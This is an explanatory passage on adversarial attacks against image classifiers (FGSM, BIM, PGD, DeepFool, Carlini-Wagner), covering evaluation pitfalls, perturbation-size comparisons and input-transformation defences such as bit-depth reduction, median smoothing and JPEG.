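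A tester can also search for the smallest budget at which the attack works. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does this for fixed-budget attacks with a binary search on ε for each image. The search takes several runs per image, but the tester can then compare the resulting perturbation size with those from DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, if the attacks use the same norm.

For PGD's random start, the attacker adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value, then proceeds as in BIM. Because the two attacks are similar, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise testers to run one of them alongside a different kind of attack instead of running both (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

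At ε = 8, PGD's random start adds noise with a root-mean-square size of 4.6 levels before the attacker has computed any gradient. It also leaves some pixels with further to move. A pixel that starts at −7 and moves up by one level in each of ten steps ends at +3, whereas under BIM it would start at 0 and end at +8. Crossing the whole box takes 2ε/α steps, or 16 here, so PGD needs more steps than BIM or longer ones.

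A software function's name isn't enough to tell which version of the attack a tester ran. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a guide to a library of attacks, lists BIM and PGD separately, but its sample PGD call turns off the random start, which makes it BIM. That call also takes only two steps, each of size ε/2. A report of a BIM or PGD test should therefore state ε, α, the number of steps, the starting point and the stopping rule.

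### How strong PGD is

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart in the box but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher losses, though they allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

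More computation still helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, a network trained to resist PGD had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a similarly trained network had an accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from one random start. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts. Each step was 0.01 long, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. Some pixels that started on the wrong side could not have reached the other, which may be part of the reason why the extra steps and starts helped.

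APGD is a later, stronger attack of the same kind that adjusts its step size as it runs. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared it to PGD with momentum, which was run for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. APGD always reached a higher loss and almost always a lower robust accuracy. PGD with a fixed step is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

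### Faults that make BIM look weak

Most faults in a BIM or PGD test show up in two plots of robust accuracy, one against the number of steps and one against ε. Accuracy should level off as the number of steps increases and fall to zero as ε increases.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated published tests of several defences on 100 images each, then corrected the faults in the attacks. Three of their cases show how much such faults can affect the results.

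| Fault in the attack | Images | Robust accuracy with the fault | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ten steps | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0% |
| Vanishing gradients | MNIST | 95% | 1% |
| Gradient used without its sign, and too few steps | CIFAR-10 | 77% | 1% |

If the model's accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the attack has used too few. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often, which would mean it had not finished. At ε = 8, the 2016 rule gives ten steps, but they write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally need up to 100 or even 1,000 one-level steps.

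If the step size α times the number of steps is less than ε, the attacker can't use the whole budget. Ten one-level steps never move a pixel by more than ten levels, so BIM produces the same image at ε = 10 and at every larger ε, and the curve against ε is flat from that point on. This can't explain the floor in the 2016 results, because Kurakin and colleagues always took more than ε steps.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that shrinking the step beyond a certain limit made the attack only marginally stronger. When the step is too long, pixels jump back and forth across the box, which makes the loss jump from one step to the next.

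**Vanishing gradients.** If a network is confident enough, the computed gradient can be exactly zero, so its sign is zero and BIM returns the original image. Suppose the true class leads every other class by 10 logits. Each other class has a probability of at most about 0.00005, which is small but still usable. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, makes the logits much larger. If it makes them 30 times larger, the lead becomes 300 and the other classes' probabilities fall to about 10⁻¹³⁰. A 32-bit number can't represent anything that small, so the gradient is computed as zero.

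A BIM attack that computes its gradient from the softmax probabilities can fail, leaving robust accuracy close to clean accuracy whatever the perturbation budget ε or the number of steps. Testing with a very large ε exposes this fault. When ε is half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey, so Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can do better than random guessing. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is not working properly. Pintor and colleagues corrected the attack by computing the gradient from the logits instead.

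A targeted attack avoids the problem because the network gives the target class almost no probability, so the gradient of the loss for that class remains large. Katzir and Elovici show that this is why simple targeted attacks get past defensive distillation. The same difference might explain why BIM stalled at 26% in 2016 while its targeted version did not. However, Inception v3's default training includes label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, so the cause remains uncertain.

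**Leaving out the sign** makes the attack step along the raw gradient, which is often so small that the image hardly changes and accuracy barely falls as ε grows. Restoring the sign makes every step α long again. In the case in the table, Pintor and colleagues also raised the number of steps from 50 to 100.

An attack may fool the network at step 6 but no longer fool it by step 10, so it should keep the most successful image it finds. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD functions in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image even when only an earlier one had worked. With this flaw, robust accuracy can rise as the attacker takes more steps.

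Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an iterative attack beats a single-step one, and this fault can affect the result. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the developers of a defence called Sabre replied that the check would hold if iterative attacks perturbed only images that the network still classified correctly. They have a point about attacks that continue after the network misclassifies an image and return the last version, but a tester can easily correct that, so it doesn't excuse a failed check.

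Tests by Strauss and colleagues show that a poorly built BIM attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. They trained ten MNIST networks on different random samples of the data and averaged their outputs. The ensemble scored 92% against BIM at ε = 0.2 but only 57% against FGSM at ε = 0.3. BIM's smaller budget is unlikely to explain the gap, because with the same budgets BIM was the stronger attack on single networks, leaving accuracy at 11% compared with 40% for FGSM. When BIM followed the gradient of just one of the ten networks instead of the average of all ten, it cut the ensemble's accuracy to 71%. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the averaged gradients pulled towards different maxima and blocked one another. The ensemble's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 therefore can't be higher than 71%.

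## Why FGSM and BIM leave larger perturbations than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

An attacker can work out the length of an FGSM perturbation without running the attack. All n pixel values move by ε, so the L2 norm is the square root of n terms of ε²:

‖δ‖₂ = ε√n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the perturbation has a length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size for Inception v3, has 268,203 values, and the same ε gives a length of 16.2. The longer perturbation is no easier to see, because every pixel still moves by eight levels. To compare images of different sizes fairly, we can use the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

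Clipping at black and white can only shorten an FGSM perturbation. For BIM, ε√n is an upper bound, because some pixels can end short of the limit. If half the pixels change by eight levels and half by four, as in the previous section's example, the length on a CIFAR-10 image is 1.37 instead of 1.74.

The length of a DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner perturbation depends on how far the image lies from the nearest point that the network labels differently, so no such formula exists for these attacks.

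### How DeepFool works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier that has two classes. The boundary between the classes is then flat, and the shortest route to a flat surface is perpendicular to it. Let the margin m be the amount by which the classifier's score must move to reach the boundary, and let w contain the amount by which each pixel moves the score in that direction, per unit of change. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

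δ = (m / ‖w‖₂²) w, and its length is m / ‖w‖₂.

For a four-pixel image with weights (0.02, −0.05, 0.01, 0.01) per level and a margin of 0.36, the L2 norm of the weights is 0.0557. The shortest perturbation is therefore 0.36 / 0.0557 = 6.5 levels long, and is roughly (2.3, −5.8, 1.2, 1.2). The second pixel changes most because it has the most influence on the score.

The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so DeepFool approximates them with flat ones and corrects the approximation as it goes:

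1. At the current image, compute the logits and their gradients with respect to the pixels.
2. For each wrong class, find the gap between its logit and the logit of the original label. Divide the gap by the L2 norm of its gradient to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Move the image perpendicularly onto the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the image settles on the boundary.
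5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to carry the image across.

The nearest boundary is not always with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. The gap to dog is 1 and the gap to truck is 3. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths of 0.05 and 0.3 per level, the dog boundary is about 20 levels away and the truck boundary only 10, so DeepFool moves the image toward the truck boundary.

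The corrections matter when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose that, after the image has moved s levels in a fixed direction, the original class still leads by

1 − 0.1s + 0.0016s².

Based on the slope at the start, DeepFool first moves the image 10 levels, where the lead should vanish. The lead is still 0.16 there, so DeepFool uses the new slope to calculate a second step of 2.35 levels. A third step of 0.15 brings the image to the boundary at 12.5 levels, and DeepFool then increases the total by 2%, to 12.75. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps on real networks.

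Each DeepFool step is the shortest one to an estimated boundary, but several such steps may not add up to the smallest perturbation. DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, without looking for a smaller perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest one.

FGSM and DeepFool give different results, but *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that both rely on a linear approximation. FGSM approximates the training loss, while DeepFool approximates the classifier's outputs. The gradient of the loss combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities. In the cat example, FGSM would follow a mixture of the directions towards dog and truck, while DeepFool would pick one.

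### How the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack works

Carlini-Wagner treats the search for a short perturbation as a trade-off between distance and misclassification. For a chosen wrong class t, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, but never less than −κ. While another class leads, f is positive, so reducing it moves the image towards t. Once t leads by κ, f stops falling and only the distance term still matters. The confidence parameter κ is therefore the lead at which the attacker stops asking for more. With κ = 0, the attacker is satisfied as soon as t draws level.

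*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* turns this formula into an attack as follows:

1. Choose t and κ.
2. Replace each pixel value by ½(tanh v + 1), where v can be any number. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack needs no clipping.
3. Pick a value of c and adjust the v's by gradient descent to minimise the sum.
4. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller c, and if it fails, try a larger one. Keep the shortest perturbation that works.
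5. Round the pixels to whole levels. If rounding undoes the attack, change individual pixels by one level until it works again.

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching class t relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image almost unchanged. In the paper's MNIST experiments, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer, because the first steps of gradient descent moved the image quickly towards the target class and did little to limit the distance. The binary search in step 4 looks for the smallest c with which the attack succeeds.

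The choice of f also affects the length of the perturbation. Cross-entropy has a tiny gradient near a confidently classified image and a much larger one near the decision boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. In one comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, perturbations were about 25% longer on average with cross-entropy than with the difference between logits.

Searching for a shorter perturbation takes time. Xu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack took 10 to 12 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepFool, 0.2 for BIM and 0.02 for FGSM. FGSM's inventors designed it for speed, and an attacker who uses it accepts a longer perturbation in return.

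### Two reasons for the extra length

A linear classifier lets us separate two reasons why FGSM perturbations are large. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, whatever its weight, and the attacker usually sets ε higher than needed to change the image's classification.

FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker uses the smallest ε that works, m/‖w‖₁, the perturbation has a length of m√n/‖w‖₁. On the four-pixel image, the absolute weights sum to 0.09, so ε is 0.36/0.09 = 4 levels. The FGSM perturbation is (4, −4, 4, 4), with a length of 8, compared with 6.5 for the shortest perturbation that works.

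In general, dividing the FGSM length by the shortest length gives

√n‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁,

which is the root-mean-square weight divided by the average absolute weight. If all the weights have the same size, this ratio is 1 and FGSM finds the shortest perturbation. If the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, the ratio is √(π/2), or about 1.25, whatever the number of pixels.

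The ratio is larger when a few pixels carry most of the weight. If 1% of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0.001, the ratio is about 9, because FGSM moves thousands of nearly useless pixels as far as the useful ones. The ratio cannot exceed √n.

A fixed ε can make an FGSM perturbation ten times longer than necessary. Suppose FGSM needs to change each pixel by only one level to fool the classifier on a CIFAR-10 image. That perturbation has a length of 0.22, and the shortest possible one has a length of 0.17 if the weights are Gaussian. An attacker who sets ε to eight levels produces a perturbation of length 1.74, ten times the minimum. Moving all pixels equally accounts for a factor of 1.25, and the choice of ε accounts for the remaining factor of eight.

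Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 finds the same minimum perturbation as DeepFool on this linear classifier, because both search for the nearest point on the same flat boundary. Their results can differ only when the boundary is curved.

### How large the two effects are on real networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average length of each perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. They gave FGSM a single ε for each network and dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.047 for FGSM and 0.0019 for DeepFool, a ratio of about 25. On another ImageNet network, CaffeNet, the ratio was 13. On a small MNIST network, the FGSM perturbation was on average as long as the image.

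Setting one ε for a whole dataset means that easy images are changed more than necessary. The first section listed the smallest L∞ changes that fooled a model on ten images: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12 levels. To fool it on nine of the ten, an attacker with a single ε needs 9 levels, although the average image needs only 4.2. DeepFool stops separately on each image, so part of its advantage comes from fitting the perturbation size to the image.

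The same paper also reports a version of DeepFool that minimises the L∞ norm, which makes it possible to estimate how much equal movement contributes. Each of its steps has size m/‖w‖₁ and follows the signs of the weights, so on a linear classifier with two classes it is exactly the smallest successful FGSM step. Comparing FGSM with this version therefore removes the effect of equal movement and leaves the effect of using one ε and a single step. Dividing the L2 ratio by the L∞ ratio gives a rough estimate of the effect of equal movement.

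| Network | FGSM ÷ DeepFool in L2 | FGSM ÷ DeepFool in L∞ | Estimated effect of equal movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The published figures have only one or two significant digits, so the estimates are imprecise. All the estimates are above 1.25, which suggests that the gradients of these networks are more uneven than Gaussian weights. On three of the four networks, the wasted budget and the single step enlarged the perturbations more than equal movement did.

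An experiment on ImageNet suggests that changing every pixel by the same amount has an effect of similar size. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) ran targeted iterative attacks on ResNet-50, each with 1,000 images. One attack followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and another followed only its sign, as BIM does. They scaled every step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total. The plain-gradient attack needed 55 steps on average to reach the target class, while the sign attack needed 116.

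On a linear classifier, this ratio of steps would be the square of the ratio of L2 lengths, so the ratio of lengths would be √(116/55), or about 1.45. This is within the range of estimates in the table.

Ozbulak and colleagues also repeated the test in the usual way, multiplying the gradient or its sign by the same constant. The order then reversed, and the attack took 80 steps with the sign and 114 with the plain gradient, because taking the sign made each step much larger. They conclude that BIM is known as a fast attack because of these larger steps, not because the sign gives a better direction.

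### Measured sizes of each attack

Xu and colleagues measured the perturbations of several attacks on the first 100 correctly classified images of each dataset. The averages below use pixel values from 0 to 1. "Next" attacks target the class numbered immediately after the correct one, and "least likely" attacks target the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ |
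|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.863 | 0.016 | 3.009 | 0.008 |
| BIM | 0.368 | 0.008 | 1.406 | 0.004 |
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 0.028 | 0.726 | 0.027 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next | 0.288 | 0.034 | 0.666 | 0.019 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely | 0.358 | 0.042 | 1.027 | 0.031 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞, next | 0.446 | 0.012 | 1.312 | 0.006 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞, least likely | 0.527 | 0.014 | 1.909 | 0.010 |

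The formula ε√n predicts the FGSM lengths well. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ norm of 0.016 is about four levels, which gives a length of 0.87, and the measured length was 0.863. On ImageNet, with 224 × 224-pixel images, two levels give 3.04, and the measured length was 3.009.

The formula overestimates the perturbation's length on MNIST because of clipping. With a largest change of 0.302, it predicts 8.5, but the measured length was 5.9. FGSM changed only 56% of the pixels.

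BIM's perturbations were less than half as long as FGSM's, mainly because Xu and colleagues gave BIM half the budget (ε). On CIFAR-10, BIM's budget of two levels per pixel allows a length of up to 0.43. Its average was 0.368, or 85% of that limit, so stopping short of the limit explains much less of the difference than the smaller ε does.

The L2 sizes in the table partly support the usual view that FGSM and BIM leave large perturbations and that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner leave small ones. FGSM's perturbations were the largest on both datasets, almost four times the size of DeepFool's. But on CIFAR-10, BIM's were only 3% larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack when that attack targeted the least likely class, and they were smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, whichever target it used.

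Xu and colleagues used FGSM, BIM and DeepFool to produce any wrong label, but used the Carlini-Wagner attacks to produce a particular one. They also adjusted the attacks, where possible, to produce confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence was 98% for the Carlini-Wagner L2 images, 95% for BIM and 73% for DeepFool, which has no confidence setting and stops just past the decision boundary. DeepFool's perturbations are therefore smaller partly because its mistakes are less confident.

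### Searching for the smallest ε

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM and BIM succeeded on each image, and compared the results with those of Carlini-Wagner in L∞. For each image, it tried every wrong class as the target, or a sample of 100 on ImageNet, and kept the easiest target.

| Average L∞ of the easiest target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
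|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| BIM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |

On CIFAR-10, BIM found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner, and on ImageNet FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner tied at about one level. FGSM did clearly worse than the other two on the smaller images, and it failed on about half of them when it had to reach a random target class.

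The search can make FGSM and BIM competitive even in L2, a norm they weren't designed for. On CIFAR-10, BIM's average L∞ norm of 0.0078 means that its average L2 norm was at most 0.0078 × 55.4, or 0.43. The upper bound for FGSM is 0.83. DeepFool's average L2 norm on the same network was 0.85, which is above both bounds. Carlini-Wagner's L2 attack was still much better than all three, at 0.17. On MNIST and ImageNet, the upper bounds for FGSM and BIM are above DeepFool's averages, so they don't show which attack left larger perturbations.

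Cinà and colleagues ran a similar search in a much larger comparison. They scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found for each image. An attack that matched the smallest perturbation on every image would score 100%. The CIFAR-10 scores are averages over five networks, four of them defended.

In L∞ on CIFAR-10, the best BIM implementation scored 94.6%, compared with 62.9% for FGSM, 62.5% for a Carlini-Wagner implementation and 46.8% for a DeepFool implementation. The last three scores were among the five worst, and better implementations of those attacks might score higher. Still, BIM, a fixed-budget attack, found much smaller perturbations with a search for ε than these implementations of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which are designed to find small ones.

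BIM's high score is partly due to its extra computation, about 1,000 gradient computations per image compared with DeepFool's 130 or so. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it finds, whereas BIM's search for ε keeps trying smaller perturbations after a success.

DeepFool also did poorly in L2, the norm it was designed for, with two implementations scoring 40.6% and 32.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a version of BIM that limits the L2 norm instead of L∞ ranked third among the L2 attacks. The implementation also matters, since another library's L2 version of BIM had the lowest score on CIFAR-10, 22.6%.

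### How κ and the target change the length

The Carlini-Wagner attack stops being a small-perturbation attack when the attacker sets κ high. On a linear classifier, the target's logit must first make up the margin m and then build a lead of κ, so the perturbation has a length of

(m + κ) / ‖w‖₂.

If the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 5, an attack with κ = 40 produces a perturbation nine times as long as one with κ = 0. Curved boundaries change this ratio, but a more confident misclassification still usually requires a larger perturbation.

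Attackers have good reason to accept the extra length, because images made with a higher κ are more likely to fool other networks too. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports an experiment with two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, in which images made to fool one network were tested on the other. The success rate on the second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. A tester who uses Carlini-Wagner to simulate an attacker who can't inspect the network is therefore likely to choose a high κ, and the perturbations will no longer be small.

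Unlike Carlini-Wagner, BIM can't increase the target's lead indefinitely. Ozbulak and colleagues show that its gradients vanish, as described in the previous section, once the network is confident in the target class. Carlini-Wagner doesn't have this problem because it uses the difference between logits, which can keep growing.

The choice of target also affects the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, with κ = 0, the average Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbation was 0.32 for the easiest target, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest. A published perturbation size for this attack is therefore hard to interpret without both κ and the way the attacker chose the target.

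### Why the order reverses in L∞

Xu and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were the smallest in L2, but its largest change to a single pixel was almost twice FGSM's and more than three times BIM's. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack's largest change to a single pixel was even greater. The ranking reversed in the same way on ImageNet.

In the four-pixel example, DeepFool's perturbation, (2.3, −5.8, 1.2, 1.2), is smaller than FGSM's, (4, −4, 4, 4), in L2 but larger in L∞, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. DeepFool changes the most influential pixel by 5.8 levels, while FGSM changes every pixel by 4. This happens because minimising L2 concentrates the change where it has the most effect.

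A perturbation's peak is larger relative to its root-mean-square size when the image has many pixels. With 3,072 Gaussian weights, the largest is typically about 3.6 times the root-mean-square weight. The smallest L2 perturbation would then have an L2 norm 20% smaller than that of the smallest successful FGSM step, but an L∞ norm nearly three times as large. DeepFool's measured perturbations on CIFAR-10 were even more concentrated, with a peak about 6.6 times their root-mean-square size.

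A defence that withstands changes of up to four levels at every pixel covers the FGSM perturbations that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's largest change to any pixel averaged about seven levels, so many of its perturbations would exceed that limit, even though most people would call them smaller than FGSM's.

### When a minimum-norm attack leaves a visible change

A minimum-norm attack has no upper limit on perturbation size, so the perturbation can be large if an image lies far from every decision boundary or the attack takes an inefficient path to one. On such an image, FGSM and BIM would keep the perturbation within ε and fail.

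Xu and colleagues left DeepFool out of their MNIST tests because it made the digits unrecognisable to people. They believe their MNIST network's decision boundaries were too nonlinear for DeepFool's linear approximation to work.

Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues compared FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks and three datasets of small images in *Testing the limits* (2025). They set ε to 0.2, or 51 levels, for FGSM and to 0.1 for PGD. On a 32 × 32 colour image, that FGSM budget allows a perturbation of length 11, about 47 times the DeepFool average that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Yet Zarras and colleagues judged DeepFool's perturbations more visible.

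The attacks' effects on accuracy offer a possible explanation. On MNIST, DeepFool lowered the accuracy of LeNet, a small network, by 93 percentage points, while FGSM lowered it by 11 and PGD by 1. DeepFool may have changed images as much as was needed to get them misclassified, including images on which the other attacks failed. PGD's 40 steps of 0.001 could move each pixel by at most 0.04 from its starting point, less than half of the attack's budget.

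Average lengths can mislead for the same reason. If a tester averages only over successful attacks, an attack that fails on the difficult images seems to need smaller perturbations than one that succeeds on all of them. A fair comparison should use only the images on which both attacks succeed and report the success rates separately. The tester should measure the difference between the saved original and adversarial images in both L2 and L∞, since the budget in the attack's settings is only an upper limit on the perturbation.

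## Transforming the input before it is classified

The transformation has to disrupt the perturbation enough to undo the attack but leave the picture recognisable. The network needs no retraining, and the extra computation is small. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025), ResNet-50 took 5 milliseconds to classify an image, and 8 with JPEG compression added. Bit-depth reduction, median smoothing and JPEG are among the simplest transformations. Except where stated, the attackers in the experiments below did not know about the transformation.

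### Bit-depth reduction

Reducing an image's bit depth allows fewer values per pixel. To reduce an image to i bits, Xu and colleagues multiply each value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1. One bit leaves two values, black and white, with a cutoff at 0.5. Three bits leave eight, and four bits leave sixteen.

On a purely black-and-white digit, the one-bit filter removes any change smaller than 0.5. For example, a black pixel that an attacker has raised from 0 to 0.3 goes back to 0. Real MNIST digits also have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, and a change of 0.3 can push those across the 0.5 cutoff.

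The largest change to a pixel therefore matters more here than the length of the perturbation. In Xu and colleagues' MNIST tests, FGSM changed pixels by up to 0.30, and the network classified 92% of the filtered images correctly, up from 54% without the filter. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, when aimed at the least likely class, produced perturbations little more than half as long, but their largest pixel change averaged 0.73, and the network classified only 66% of the filtered images correctly. The rule of thumb fails on these digits because the filter works better against the longer perturbation.

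Photographs behave differently because their pixel values are spread across the range. Reducing a photograph to three bits leaves only the values 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255, which are about 36 levels apart. Suppose an attacker raises each pixel by eight levels. A pixel at 112 goes to 120, and the filter rounds both values to 109, which removes the change. A pixel at 120 would also have been rounded to 109, but the attack raises it to 128, just past the halfway point, so it rounds to 146. If the original values are evenly spread, 8/36.4 or about 22% of the pixels cross a halfway point, and each of those changes by about 36 levels after filtering. The average change is therefore still about eight levels (0.22 × 36.4).

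In the linear cat-and-dog example from the FGSM section, FGSM at ε = 8/255 lowered the classifier's score by 0.96. After three-bit rounding, the expected fall is still 0.96, give or take about 0.03 depending on which pixels cross a rounding threshold. The rounding also increases the perturbation's root-mean-square size from 8 levels to 17.

### Median smoothing

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If one pixel in a 3 × 3 window is 255 and the other eight are 100, the filter outputs 100. It removes isolated specks completely and, unlike averaging, keeps most edges sharp.

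FGSM changes every pixel, so a median filter has no isolated specks to remove. In a patch of uniform grey at 100, for example, FGSM might move each pixel to 92 or 108, with no pattern to the signs. The median of a nine-pixel window is then always 92 or 108, so every filtered pixel is still eight levels from its original value. But each filtered pixel takes the majority value in its window, which matches the value FGSM gave that pixel only 64% of the time. On a linear classifier, the 36% that don't match cancel most of the effect of those that do, and the attack keeps about 27% of its effect.

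A transformation can therefore make a perturbation ineffective without making it smaller. The calculation assumes that the signs of neighbouring changes are independent. If the attacker shifts whole patches in the same direction, the majority sign usually matches the attacker's change and the perturbation survives.

### JPEG compression

JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe the steps:

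1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Lower the resolution of the colour channels.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, with one coefficient for the strength of each.
4. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to a whole number.

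Lowering the quality setting, which usually runs from 1 to 100, makes the steps bigger. The steps are also bigger for finer patterns. At quality 75, a common encoder uses a brightness step of 8 for the flat tone and 50 for the finest pattern.

In a grey image, an FGSM perturbation of eight levels with random signs changes each of the 64 coefficients by about eight, because the transform preserves L2 length. In smooth parts of the image, the coefficients for fine patterns are already close to zero. They would have to change by 25 to round to anything else, so rounding removes the perturbation from them. The coefficients for coarse patterns are spread over a wide range, so the average change survives rounding.

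After JPEG compression, the remaining perturbation looks more like random error than like the original perturbation. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measured this on a related kind of image, which attackers had altered to spoil the training of an image generator. The pixel changes clustered around two values before compression and followed a bell curve after JPEG compression at quality 25.

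### The destruction rate and the photo experiment

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure how often a transformation undoes an attack. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it:

destruction rate = fooled images classified correctly after the transformation ÷ all fooled images.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack fools it on 60 of those, and a filter restores the correct label on 30 of those 60. The destruction rate is 50%. If the filter leaves the other labels alone, accuracy under attack is 60%, because the network correctly classifies the 30 restored images and the 30 on which the attack failed.

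In their main experiment, they transformed clean and attacked images by printing them on an office printer and photographing the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped and straightened each picture before it was given to Inception v3. Each setting used 102 images. In the average case, they chose the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and confidently misclassified when attacked.

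| Top-1 destruction rate | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average case | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| BIM, average case | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class, average case | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| BIM, prefiltered | 60.0% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class, prefiltered | 87.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

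The average-case figures are rough because the network misclassified some of the clean images and the attacks failed on others, leaving roughly 35 to 80 fooled images in each cell. The gap between FGSM and BIM at ε = 4 could easily be due to chance. At ε = 16 the gap is 28 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, making FGSM the stronger one. At ε = 16, the iterative attack that targets the least likely class reduced the network's accuracy to 1% on the digital images, compared with 36% for FGSM. On the photographs, accuracy was 60% under the iterative attack and still 36% under FGSM.

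Kurakin and colleagues then tried simpler transformations on 1,000 images at ε = 16. As expected, changing brightness or contrast hardly helped, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and BIM, because brightening an image leaves the perturbation unchanged apart from clipping. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression had much higher destruction rates, up to 80% or 90% against the iterative attacks. FGSM was again the hardest to undo. Xu and colleagues note that even JPEG at quality 10 undid the attack on at most 30% of the successful FGSM images in this test.

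### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

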